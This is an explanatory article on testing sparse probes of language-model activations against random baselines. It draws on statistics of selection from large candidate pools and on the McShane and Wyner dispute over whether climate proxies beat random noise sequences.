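# Testing sparse probes of neural network activations against random baselines

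## What a sparse probe claims to find

A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts whether a text has some property, such as being in French, from a handful of the numbers that a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use sparse probes to find which parts of a language model go with which concepts. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and applied it to over 100 properties of text in seven language models. To build a sparse probe, researchers search thousands of candidates and keep the best, but a search that wide also turns up good matches among candidates that are pure noise. They guard against this with several kinds of random baselines, which they use to test different things.

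### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. An *activation* is one of these intermediate numbers, or the whole list at one layer. Activations change with the text, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

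In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running total called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Some of these layers are multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, and a *neuron* is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

a = σ(w · x + b)

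Here x is the residual stream, w and b are the neuron's own weights, and σ maps most negative sums to roughly zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by a and adds the result to the residual stream. So it has a reading side, which determines when it fires (when a is clearly above zero), and a writing side, which determines the effect of firing. The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, and any neuron in a model might be its French detector.

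The detector can also be a *direction*, which is a list of weights d, one for each activation. The dot product d · x measures how far the activations x point in that direction. A single neuron is the special case where d has a one in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere. Many researchers came to think that concepts mostly lie along other directions, because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and must use each neuron for several concepts. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that fire on many unrelated phrases.

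Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to recover those directions. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping nearly all entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is an *SAE latent*. Like a neuron, it has input weights (its row of W_enc) and an output direction (its column of W_dec). An SAE can have a very large number of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that turn the 2,304 numbers at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 latents, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

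Researchers again disagree about whether latents are better units than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they write, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The dispute doesn't matter much for a sparse probe, because neurons and latents are both *candidate pools*, sets of signals from which a selection procedure may choose, and both are large enough that the procedure can find good matches by chance.

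### Probes and the best of many

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from the model's activations. To probe for French, a researcher collects passages in many languages, labels the French ones 1 and the rest 0, runs them through the model, and records the activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this with proceedings of the European Parliament, averaging each neuron's activation over a passage. The researcher then fits weights that turn the activations into a probability that the passage is French. An ordinary probe can put weight on every neuron, while a sparse probe can use at most k neurons, chosen by a selection algorithm. With k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on one neuron's activation, and a researcher may be tempted to call that neuron "the French neuron".

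The non-French passages matter as much as the French ones, because a latent that fires on every French sentence is useless as a detector if it also fires on everything else. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) collected the latents of a Llama model that fired on each of 100 sentences in a given language. Nearly all of those latents fired just as reliably on strings of random tokens. They seem to respond to things like punctuation and whitespace.

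A probe's score on its training data, which the researcher used to select units and fit weights, is weak evidence that the probe will work on new data. Suppose someone labels ten sentences as French or not French and searches 73,728 latents for a match, but each latent fires at random with probability 1/2 on each sentence. A given latent matches all ten labels with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 72 latents will look like perfect detectors of French. On ten new sentences, those 72 latents will get about five right each.

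New sentences of this sort are a *hold-out*, data that the researcher uses only for scoring, not for selection or fitting. It is easy to break this rule without noticing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose among competing probes on separate validation data and only then scored the chosen one on a test set. They point out that if they had built probes from many SAEs and picked the best by its test score, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs beat simpler methods, because they would have used the test set for selection.

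Even if the French neuron classifies 90% of new passages correctly, we need a baseline to judge whether that score is high. A *null baseline* is the score that the same procedure gets, including its search, after the researcher has removed, by construction, the thing being tested for. In the coin example, the winner's ten out of ten on the training sentences should be compared with the score of the best of 73,728 coins, which is also ten out of ten, rather than with the five out of ten that a typical coin gets.

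Researchers in other fields met this problem earlier. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the standard analysis at the time compared many spots without correcting for their number. Climate statisticians developed a more direct check, the random-sequence test, for reconstructing past temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and other records. They replaced the records with random sequences and repeated the same selection and scoring.

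### Four senses in which a feature may be real

Suppose the search returns one latent that separates French from other text. A researcher who calls it a real French feature could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is a *generalising association*: the selected unit predicts the concept on new, independent data. The coins fail this test, but a unit can pass it without reflecting anything the language model learned. Even an untrained network with random weights gives each token its own fixed list of numbers, so its activations retain some information about the input. A latent that happens to fire on the token for *dans* will therefore pick out French passages quite well, even in new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs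 on networks with randomised weights and got many latents of roughly this type, tied to one token or a few. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations could tell positive from negative reviews with some success on sentences outside the probe's training set, presumably because the activations retained enough information about the words themselves.

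*Learned information* is the claim that the association exists because of what the language model learned in its own training. The SAE and the probe are also trained, and both can learn a good deal from the activations of a random network. Heap and colleagues caution that a random network still preserves or even amplifies structure already present in the text, and that an SAE may be faithfully describing this basic computation.

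Say that the French latent passes this test too, because nothing in an untrained network does as well. It may still be an arbitrary choice of unit. If training has moved French text to a different region of the activation space from English text, then any direction that leans even slightly towards that region carries some information about French, and a search over tens of thousands of random directions will find some that lean further than most. Korznikov and colleagues tested how far this goes for SAEs in general. They trained SAEs in which one component stayed at its random starting values, or close to them, and found that sparse probes on these latents did almost as well on average as probes on fully trained ones. If the French latent is like the average latent in that comparison, then the model may well have learned about French, but the latent has no special claim to be where that knowledge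 sits. (The comparison does not show that the information was learned in the first place. For that one needs the untrained network.)

A *privileged unit* matches the concept more closely than arbitrary directions do after an equally hard search. There is a theoretical reason to expect such units among neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes play a different role in the computation from all other directions. The literature calls these axes a "privileged basis", which the residual stream lacks. This theoretical reason doesn't establish that any particular neuron is privileged, so each one still has to be compared with arbitrary directions.

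A unit might match a concept better than any random baseline while the model does little or nothing with its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that information can be left over from an earlier step of the computation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two learned features, similar to SAE latents, that both fire on the word "green" and on contexts related to green, so they look alike by the usual descriptions. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other left it unchanged. Whether or not the second feature would also have beaten random directions, no score for how well it picks out green could have revealed that the model wasn't using it for this answer.

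Suppressing the same feature did change the model's answer to a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, the notation that web pages use for colours, the model gave the code for blue. *Use by the model* therefore has to mean that changing the unit changes a particular behaviour, namely the model's behaviour on that concept specifically. For example, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by their average activation on French minus their average on nine other languages. They then deleted the top latents' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it ran, replacing x with x − (d · x)d for a direction d of length one. The model became worse at predicting French text, while its predictions of Japanese hardly changed. Its predictions of Spanish became noticeably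 worse in some layers. In six of the layers, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "French" was too narrow a name for it.

Small effects are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only on French, and set them to zero one at a time. This raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in their smallest model and by 0.2% in their largest. The largest model may barely use its French neuron, or other neurons may carry the same information and compensate when it is removed. An experiment on one neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations.

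A claim about a unit can hold in one of the four senses without holding in all the earlier ones. Korznikov and colleagues also used their partly random SAEs to edit what a model says about particular facts, and these did about as well as trained SAEs. Evidently, a unit can be used to change the model's behaviour without being privileged.

Random baselines test different claims depending on what they randomise. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the passages and their language, so a latent that beats this baseline has some association with French, but a latent in an untrained network could beat it too. Randomising the model's weights removes the effects of training and so tests for learned information. It doesn't test whether an arbitrary direction in the trained model would have predicted French equally well, which requires keeping the trained model and randomising the directions.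 A latent that scores below random directions may still carry much of what the model learned about French. All three baselines only compare prediction scores, without changing anything inside the model as it runs, so none of them can show whether the model uses the latent.

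## Why a search over many candidates finds close matches in noise

In the coin example, a latent either matched all ten labels or failed. Real activations are graded, so researchers often measure a match by the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two sequences have no straight-line relationship. For a target y and a candidate x, each with n observations and with averages ȳ and x̄,

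r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

If someone generates x at random without looking at y, the underlying correlation is zero. In a finite sample, r will differ slightly from zero, and the largest r among many random sequences will be much further from zero. How far depends on the number of sequences, p, and the sample size, n.

### The best of p noise sequences

Subtracting the average from each sequence and rescaling the result to length one gives a unit vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The correlation r between two sequences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Gaussian noise gives a vector in a uniformly random direction. In many dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so most noise correlations are small. r² follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, whose mean is 1/(n − 1). With 119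 observations, a typical noise sequence has a correlation of about ±0.09 with the target.

Larger values quickly become rare. Apart from a factor that changes slowly,

P(|r| > t) ≈ (1 − t²)^((n−2)/2)

Among p sequences, the expected number that exceed t is p times this probability. The best sequence should therefore lie near the value of t at which the expected number is one:

p(1 − t²)^((n−2)/2) = 1, so t = √(1 − p^(−2/(n−2)))

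For more than a few dozen observations it makes little difference to write n in place of n − 2. If ln p is also small compared with n, then p^(−2/n) is close to 1 − 2 ln(p)/n, and the formula simplifies to

t ≈ √(2 ln(p)/n)

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved that as p grows, the ratio of the actual maximum to the longer formula's value tends to one for any n. The short formula is the special case in which n is large compared with ln p. When ln p is much larger than n, the arrows cover the sphere so densely that one of them points almost exactly at the target, and the best correlation approaches one.

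The climate study in the next section has 1,138 candidates and 119 years of training data. The short formula gives 0.34 and the longer one 0.33, so the best noise match has a correlation of about a third with the target. Zhang's correction for finite samples, which restores the slowly changing factor, lowers the typical value to about 0.31. The largest SAE in the previous section has 73,728 candidates. For that many candidates and 100 observations, the short formula gives 0.47 and the longer one 0.45. With 4,000 observations, both give 0.07.

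The strength of the best noise match depends on the size of the pool only through its logarithm. At n = 119, making the pool 65 times larger, from 1,138 candidates to 73,728, raises the best noise match only from 0.33 to about 0.41. Collecting more data therefore weakens chance matches far more than trimming the pool does.

These formulas rest on assumptions that activations don't fully meet. Zhang's limit allows any target, including a column of zeros and ones, as long as the candidates are independent and Gaussian. If the target is Gaussian instead, the longer formula gives an upper bound for any kind of candidate. Candidates that resemble each other will usually fall below this bound, because near-copies don't add new chances of a close match. SAE latents resemble each other and are zero on most inputs, and labels are not Gaussian, so for a sparse probe the formula is only a rough guide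 to how close a match the search would find by chance. Rerunning the search on noise or on shuffled labels measures this directly.

### What this does to a probe's accuracy

Suppose that half the passages are French, and that on the training data a unit's activation has a Gaussian distribution in each class, with the same spread. Take that spread as the unit of measurement and put the two averages at +μ and −μ. The correlation between the activation and a label of ±1 is then μ/√(1 + μ²), which gives

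μ = r/√(1 − r²),  training accuracy = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. This is the accuracy of a cut-off halfway between the averages.

With 100 training passages and 73,728 noise units, the best unit has r = 0.45, so μ is 0.50 and the training accuracy is about 0.69, which makes the unit look like a mediocre but real French detector. With 4,000 passages, r is 0.07 and the accuracy is 0.53.

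Both probes are expected to do no better than chance on independent new passages. Suppose a probe that uses a noise unit classifies a fraction q of all passages as French. Because the unit's activation is unrelated to the language, the probe is expected to classify a fraction q of the French passages correctly and 1 − q of the others. With balanced classes, its expected accuracy is therefore (q + (1 − q))/2 = 0.50, regardless of the cut-off or its accuracy in training.

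Worthless probes score 0.50 on average, but individual scores vary. On a hold-out of 100 passages, the standard deviation is five percentage points, and about one worthless probe in 35 will get 60 or more right. A researcher who uses hold-out scores to choose among several dozen winners can therefore be misled by chance.

### Noise candidates in combination

A sparse probe with k units can add up several lucky matches. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how much this helps. Let R be the highest correlation that any weighted sum of k noise candidates can reach. For independent candidates and large n,

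nR² ≈ the sum of the k largest among p squared standard normal variables

The largest of these squares is roughly 2 ln p, which gives the earlier formula, and the next few are only slightly smaller. R therefore grows almost as fast as √k. With 73,728 candidates and 4,000 passages, the ten largest squares add up to about 164, so R is about 0.20. The best ten-unit probe therefore reaches 58% training accuracy on pure noise, compared with 53% for one unit.

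In small samples the combined fit can look superb. Fan and colleagues took gene-expression data from 90 people and tried to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other measurements. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

½ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|bⱼ|

where ŷ is the prediction, the bⱼ are the coefficients, and λ sets the price of using them. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, so the Lasso selects variables as it fits. It picked 25 measurements, and an ordinary regression on those 25 gave predictions that correlated with the gene's activity at 0.92. But the best 23 noise variables would typically reach 0.99. Only the smallest models beat the noise: with three measurements the correlation was 0.70, just above the 0.69 that the best three noise variables exceed one time in ten. At four measurements the advantage was gone.

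This comparison is strict for the Lasso because the benchmark is the best fit over all possible subsets of a given size, and the Lasso doesn't search all subsets. A null baseline in the sense of the previous section would run the Lasso itself on noise, and would probably score lower. Since the correlation of 0.92 fails the stricter test, it is not evidence for the selection by itself. The 25 measurements aren't necessarily all noise, though, and Fan and colleagues point out that some relationship may exist even when the selected model can't beat the benchmark.

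Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, apply the same idea one step at a time. After s candidates have entered a model, they compute how well each remaining candidate correlates with the part of the target that the model leaves unexplained. The selection continues only if the best of these correlations is higher than noise would plausibly give. The bar has nearly the same formula as before, with p − s and n − s in place of p and n. In the climate example, after twenty candidates are in, the bar has risen slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36, because each fitted coefficient uses up an observation. (This treats the twenty as given. If they are the winners from the same pool of noise, the candidates left behind will do a little worse than fresh noise.)

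Without a limit on k, a probe can fit any target using only noise. Once its average is subtracted, the target lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Any n − 1 independent noise sequences almost surely span that space, so some weighted sum of them reproduces the target exactly. A classifier only has to put each passage on the right side of a boundary, and roughly n/2 noise sequences are usually enough for that. A linear probe with access to all 73,728 latents could therefore classify 4,000 training passages perfectly even if the labels were coin flips.

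### Freedman's paradox

In 1983, David Freedman showed that ordinary significance tests do not detect this problem. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) recounts how he filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then treated one column as the target and the other 50 as predictors. He regressed the target on all 50, kept the predictors that looked at least slightly promising, and fitted a second regression to the same rows using only those predictors.

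Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran it 1,000 times, keeping predictors with a p-value below 0.25 for the second regression. In the first regression, the predictors explained 50% of the target's variance on average, as expected for 50 noise predictors and 100 rows. The F-test, which tests whether the predictors jointly explain more than chance would, gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should for noise. The second regression explained less of the variance, 31%, but its average p-value was 0.011, well below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

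The second F-test goes wrong because it doesn't account for the discarded predictors. About a quarter of the 50 pass the screen, so the second regression has 12 or 13. That many noise predictors chosen in advance would explain about 12% of the variance, and the test in effect compares the 31% with this figure. The 31% should instead be compared with the variance that the best-looking dozen out of 50 noise predictors would explain.

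Selection also distorts the estimates. Lukacs and colleagues applied stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors according to their p-values, to 20 noise predictors and 40 observations. When the final model included a noise predictor, the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time. When the procedure selected a predictor with a weak but real effect of 0.05, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value. The procedure selects a weak predictor mainly in samples where chance exaggerates its effect, so a real but weak French neuron will also tend to look better in the search than it does afterwards.

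### False finds among strong signals

In these examples almost everything in the pool was noise. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated pools that contained some real predictors and found that in most samples a large percentage of the selected variables was still noise, especially when there were many candidates relative to observations.

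Such mistakes occur even when the signals are strong and the candidates are independent. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 independent candidates and 1,010 observations. The target is the sum of 200 of the candidates, each with a coefficient of 4, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. This problem is easy enough that an ordinary regression on all 1,000 candidates almost certainly gives the 200 real ones the largest coefficients.

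The Lasso did worse. Researchers usually start it with λ so high that every coefficient is zero, then lower λ so that candidates enter one after another. Over 100 simulations, the first false candidate entered after about 32 of the 200 real ones on average. By the time all the real ones had entered, 15% of the selected candidates were false.

The penalty causes this because it shrinks the coefficients of the selected candidates as well as removing the others. A real candidate with a true coefficient of 4 may enter with a coefficient of 1, which leaves three quarters of its effect in the unexplained part of the target. With dozens of strong candidates in the model, these leftovers together act like noise, and among 800 irrelevant candidates some will happen to match that noise better than the remaining real ones do. Su and colleagues proved that the problem persists even if the target contains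 no noise. For a given share of real candidates, they derived a curve that sets a minimum proportion of false finds for every proportion of real ones found, whatever the choice of λ.

Ranking candidates by their individual correlations with the target is simpler than using the Lasso but has the same weakness. The other 199 signals act as noise in each candidate's score. In the simulation above, this noise gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.44 times the average score of a real candidate. By that calculation, around 20 of the 800 irrelevant candidates would outrank the median real one.

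How far this applies to a sparse probe depends on how many units the model spreads a concept over. The proof assumes that the real candidates make up a fixed share of the pool, however small. When they are very few, the leftovers stay small and the Lasso finds the real ones first. In simulations with 1,000 candidates (p) and 1,000 observations (n), false finds began to come markedly early once there were more than about 72 real signals, which is n/(2 ln p). A concept carried by five latents may therefore be safe from this effect, but one spread over hundreds is not. The transition isn't sharp. With 250 observations, 1,000 candidates and only 18 strong signals, false finds still averaged 13% of selections by the time the Lasso had selected all 18.

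A probe built from such a list could predict very well on new data, because the real signals are on the list too. High hold-out accuracy for the whole probe therefore doesn't show that each of its members is a real signal. Estimating how many members are false requires another method, such as knockoffs, which are decoy copies of the candidates.

### Slowly varying series

All the formulas so far assume that the n observations are independent, but yearly temperatures are not, since a warm year tends to follow a warm year. Many other natural records drift in the same way. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate between 1866 and 1911. Both had been falling for decades, and two series that each drift in one direction will correlate strongly whatever the reasons for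 the drift.

The drift need not have a cause. A random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a new random step, drifts by chance. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold regressed independent random walks on each other, and the standard test gave a significant result in about three quarters of the cases. McShane and Wyner (2011), in *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies*, simulated 1,000 pairs of independent random walks, each 149 steps long, and showed that the correlations within pairs are often large.

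For milder dependence there is a simple correction. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With φ = 0 the series is independent noise, and with φ = 1 it is a random walk. Values h steps apart have a correlation of φʰ. If two such series are independent of each other and have coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, the variance of their sample correlation is approximately

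(1/n)(1 + 2φ₁φ₂ + 2φ₁²φ₂² + …) = (1/n)(1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂)

Independent observations would give 1/n. The two series therefore behave as if they had only

n_eff = n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

observations, which statisticians call the effective sample size. Only the product of the two coefficients matters. If either series is free of memory, smoothness in the other does no harm.

McShane and Wyner report that the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is nearly 0.6 in the Northern Hemisphere record, and at least 0.5 for a third of their climate records. With φ₁ = 0.6 for temperature and φ₂ = 0.5 for the noise, the product is 0.3, and the effective sample size falls from 119 years to 119 × 0.7/1.3, or about 64. The best of 1,138 such noise sequences would correlate with temperature at about 0.44 instead of 0.33. For smoother noise with φ₂ = 0.9, the effective sample size falls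 to about 36 years and the best match rises to 0.57. These figures are probably too low for the real record, because McShane and Wyner find that temperature has a longer memory than a first-order series. As both coefficients approach one, the effective sample size goes to zero, and extending the record no longer helps.

Tokens in a text depend on each other too. Suppose a researcher trains a French probe on 4,000 single tokens from 40 passages of 100 tokens each, and all tokens in a passage have the same label. Suppose a noise unit's activations on two tokens of the same passage correlate at just 0.1, perhaps because the unit responds faintly to the topic. By the same reasoning as for time series, the variance of r grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves an effective sample of about 370. The best of 73,728 such units then reaches a correlation of 0.24 and a training accuracy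 of 60%, while the formula for independent tokens gives 0.07 and 53%. Averaging each unit's activation over a passage, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the parliamentary proceedings, avoids this error because it counts each passage once.

Dependence between tokens can also bias the held-out score. If the researcher holds out random tokens, most of them come from passages that also supplied training tokens, so a noise unit that happened to match the labels in those passages will have an expected held-out accuracy above 0.50. Holding out whole passages removes this advantage, and climate statisticians hold out unbroken blocks of years for the same reason.

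## Testing temperature proxies against random sequences

Thermometer records for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole go back only to about 1850. Climate scientists estimate earlier temperatures from *proxies*, which are natural records that respond to temperature, such as tree rings, ice cores and layers of lake mud. They fit a model that predicts the thermometer record from the proxies in the years that both cover, then apply it to older proxy values. Statistically, this is much like fitting a sparse probe, with proxies in place of neurons and years in place of passages.

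McShane and Wyner tested how well a large set of proxies predicted held-out temperatures, and found that some kinds of random sequence predicted them better. *The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed their paper with 13 responses and a reply. The dispute concerned how much researchers can learn from the proxies about temperatures in the centuries before 1850. Thermometers have measured the warming since then directly.

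### The hold-out test

McShane and Wyner took their proxies from a database that the climate scientist Michael Mann and his colleagues published in 2008. They excluded 71 of its 1,209 series, the reconstructions already fitted to European temperatures, leaving 1,138 candidates. Their target was the average land temperature of the Northern Hemisphere in each of the 149 years from 1850 to 1998.

They held out 30 consecutive years, for example 1900 to 1929, and fitted a Lasso to the other 119. To choose the penalty λ, they split the 119 years into five parts, predicted each part from a model fitted to the other four, and kept the λ with the smallest error over ten repetitions. They then fitted the Lasso with this λ to all 119 years, predicted the 30 held-out years, and recorded the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. They repeated this procedure for all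 120 possible 30-year blocks in the 149 years.

Earlier studies had held out only the beginning and the end of the record. Predicting those blocks is closest to the real task of extrapolating into the past, but McShane and Wyner saw two problems with relying on them. The first decades are cold and flat and the last are warm and rising, so a method that just continues the level and slope at the edge of its training data will do well on both. Researchers in the field also know what these two periods look like, which may have influenced how they collected and processed the proxies.

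The simplest alternative to using the proxies is to predict the average of the 119 training years for every held-out year, which gives a flat line. The proxies beat the flat line on 57% of the blocks, but it is harder to beat than it looks. Nychka and Li (2011) point out that noise in the proxies pulls the fitted coefficients towards zero, so a reconstruction can follow the basic pattern of temperature and still have a larger RMSE than a flat line. McShane and Wyner also tried an ARMA model, which predicts each year's temperature from recent temperatures and recent prediction errors. It beat the proxies on 86% of the blocks. But on the last 30 years, both the flat line and the ARMA model missed the warming completely, while the proxies caught part of it.

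### Noise in place of proxies

To test whether 57% was better than chance, McShane and Wyner replaced all 1,138 proxies with random sequences and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of λ. They called these sequences *pseudo-proxies*. Climate scientists mostly use that word for a real or simulated temperature series with noise added, and Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford (2011) objected to the new usage.

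All the noise was first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), with φ ranging from 0 (white noise) to 1 (random walks). Two further kinds had φ = 0.25 and φ = 0.4, the average values for the proxies in two of Mann's studies. For the last kind, McShane and Wyner estimated φ for each of the 1,138 proxies and generated one noise series with each value, so that the noise pool matched the proxy pool in smoothness.

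| Noise | φ | Hold-out prediction, compared with the proxies | Noise as a share of selected variables in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | about as good overall | 37.8% |
| Weak AR(1) | 0.25 | worse | 43.5% |
| Weak AR(1) | 0.4 | worse | 47.9% |
| Matched AR(1) | each proxy's own | better | 53.0% |
| Random walk | 1 | better | 27.9% |

To see how much the noise scores varied by chance, McShane and Wyner drew 100 sets of noise for each block. The proxies did not do significantly better than matched noise or random walks on any block. They did significantly better than white noise on many blocks near the two ends of the record and significantly worse on some in the middle.

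Weak AR(1) noise was a common baseline in climate research, but it did worse than both white noise and the flat line. A reconstruction could therefore pass the usual test and still be no better than the training average. With white noise, the Lasso selects very few series, so its predictions stay close to the average. Weak AR(1) noise probably leads to larger errors because it matches the training temperatures slightly more closely by chance, so the Lasso uses it, but these matches fade soon after the gap begins. With φ = 0.4, values three years apart have a correlation of only 0.06.

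The matched noise performed better than the proxies and the second kind of weak noise performed worse, although both kinds of noise have about the same average φ. The difference must come from the spread of φ. Some proxies are very smooth, so the matched pool contains some very smooth noise. Smoother noise tends to match a smooth target more closely by chance, so a search for the best candidates will favour those series.

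### Noise alongside proxies

In a second test, McShane and Wyner pooled the 1,138 proxies with 1,138 noise series and counted how many of the variables selected by the Lasso were noise. About 50% would be noise if the proxies were noise of the same kind, and close to zero if the proxies had much more signal than the noise series. The shares, in the last column of the table, ran from 27.9% to 53.0%. McShane and Wyner concluded that the Lasso did not find substantially more signal in the proxies than in the noise.

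However, the two halves differ in more than signal, which makes 50% an imprecise benchmark. White noise is less smooth than the proxies, so it has fewer close chance matches with temperature and would make up less than half of the selection even if the proxies were useless. Rougier (2011) identified a bias in the other direction. If real proxies correlate with each other, the Lasso tends to select one and pass over the rest, because the others add little. Independent noise series don't crowd each other out in this way. The 53.0% for matched noise is the fairest of the five figures as far as smoothness goes, but it is still open to Rougier's objection. (Knockoffs copy the correlations between candidates as well.)

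Random walks were one of the two best kinds of noise at predicting held-out temperatures, yet, oddly, the Lasso selected them least often. McShane and Wyner don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the Lasso needs only a few of them. Random walks consist mainly of slow movements. On average, the three slowest wave shapes account for about 83% of a random walk's variance around its mean. A handful of random walks can therefore reproduce the slow part of the temperature record. More of them would add little, so the Lasso selects proxies to fit the faster changes. The share of selected variables counts every variable equally, whatever the size of its coefficient, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction comes from noise.

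### How noise can predict held-out temperatures

The random sequences had no connection with temperature, and the Lasso never saw the held-out years. The noise did well anyway because most of the held-out blocks lay between two stretches of training data. Suppose a random walk has the value a in the last training year before the gap and b in the first one after it, L years later. Then s years into the gap, its value has

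mean a + (b − a)s/L and variance s(L − s)/L

where the unit of variance is that of a single step. The mean is a straight line from a to b. The same is true of any weighted sum of random walks, with weights that depend only on the training years. If the Lasso has found a sum that matches temperature on both sides of the gap, its prediction inside the gap will therefore wander around a straight line between two roughly correct temperatures. Because temperature also changes slowly, this is a decent guess.

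A block at the end of the record touches the training data on only one side. For a random walk, the typical deviation grows to about 5.5 steps by the thirtieth year of such a block, compared with at most 2.8 steps in the middle of an interior block. Rougier therefore argued that blocks at the end would make a more powerful test.

The way McShane and Wyner chose λ may also have helped the smooth noise. They repeated the five-way split, which makes sense only if the splits were random. If they were, most left-out years had training years right beside them. This would have given smooth noise an advantage, as it does when tokens are held out at random from a passage, and the Lasso would have scored better by relying on it.

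Kaplan (2011) showed that a large pool of noise amounts to a fixed rule for interpolation. He used ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients and so keeps every candidate, where the Lasso would drop most of them. Its errors were smaller than the Lasso's, but the ranking was similar, and noise with φ of 0.9 or more again beat the proxies. Leaving aside some adjustments for averages and scaling, the ridge prediction for the held-out years v from the training years c is

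ŷ_v = S_vc (S_cc + λI)⁻¹ y_c

Each entry of the matrix S measures how similar two years are by multiplying each candidate's values in those years and averaging the products over all p candidates. If the candidates are independent AR(1) noise, the entry for years i and j approaches φ^|i−j| as p grows, so similarity depends only on how close the years are in time. The reconstruction then approaches kriging, a geostatistical method that here fills the gap from the surrounding temperatures according to their dates. With φ = 0.99, the errors of the noise "reconstructions" differed from those of kriging by only about 0.005°C.

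On this account, McShane and Wyner had compared two methods that both have some skill, regression on proxies and interpolation in time. Kaplan argued that proxies can still be useful even if they predict less accurately than interpolation, since a good forecasting system combines its sources of information. He proposed testing whether adding proxies to a time-series model improves its predictions. McShane and Wyner endorsed this idea in their reply.

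They answered part of the objection in their original paper. Real proxies are also smooth, so they should be able to interpolate as the noise does, and any information they contain about temperature should give them an advantage. This is a good argument, particularly for the comparison with matched noise. Even McIntyre and McKitrick (2011), who had published similar results for an earlier set of proxies in 2005, called it surprising how far the noise outperformed the proxies. The matched noise may have done so well because it copied the smoothness of each proxy but not the similarity between proxies, so it included fewer near-copies and offered more chances of a close match.

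McShane and Wyner also tested the first and last 30-year blocks separately, using a different model based on the 93 proxies that go back a thousand years. They reduced these proxies to ten principal components, weighted sums that capture the variation the proxies share. Matched noise had a lower error than the proxy model in 24.1% of simulations for the first block and 20.6% for the last, and random walks did in 16.4% and 32.2%. The proxies usually had the lower error, but the random sequences did better more often than the conventional 5% threshold allows. Because the method changed along with the blocks, the choice of blocks may not be the only reason the proxies did better in this test.

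Testing on 30-year blocks may also favor noise over proxies. Haran and Urban (2011) note that borehole temperatures record only slow changes, and that influences other than temperature affect tree rings from year to year. Such proxies might predict temperature poorly over 30 years but better over centuries. Smooth noise can't follow temperature for long outside the training data, except by luck.

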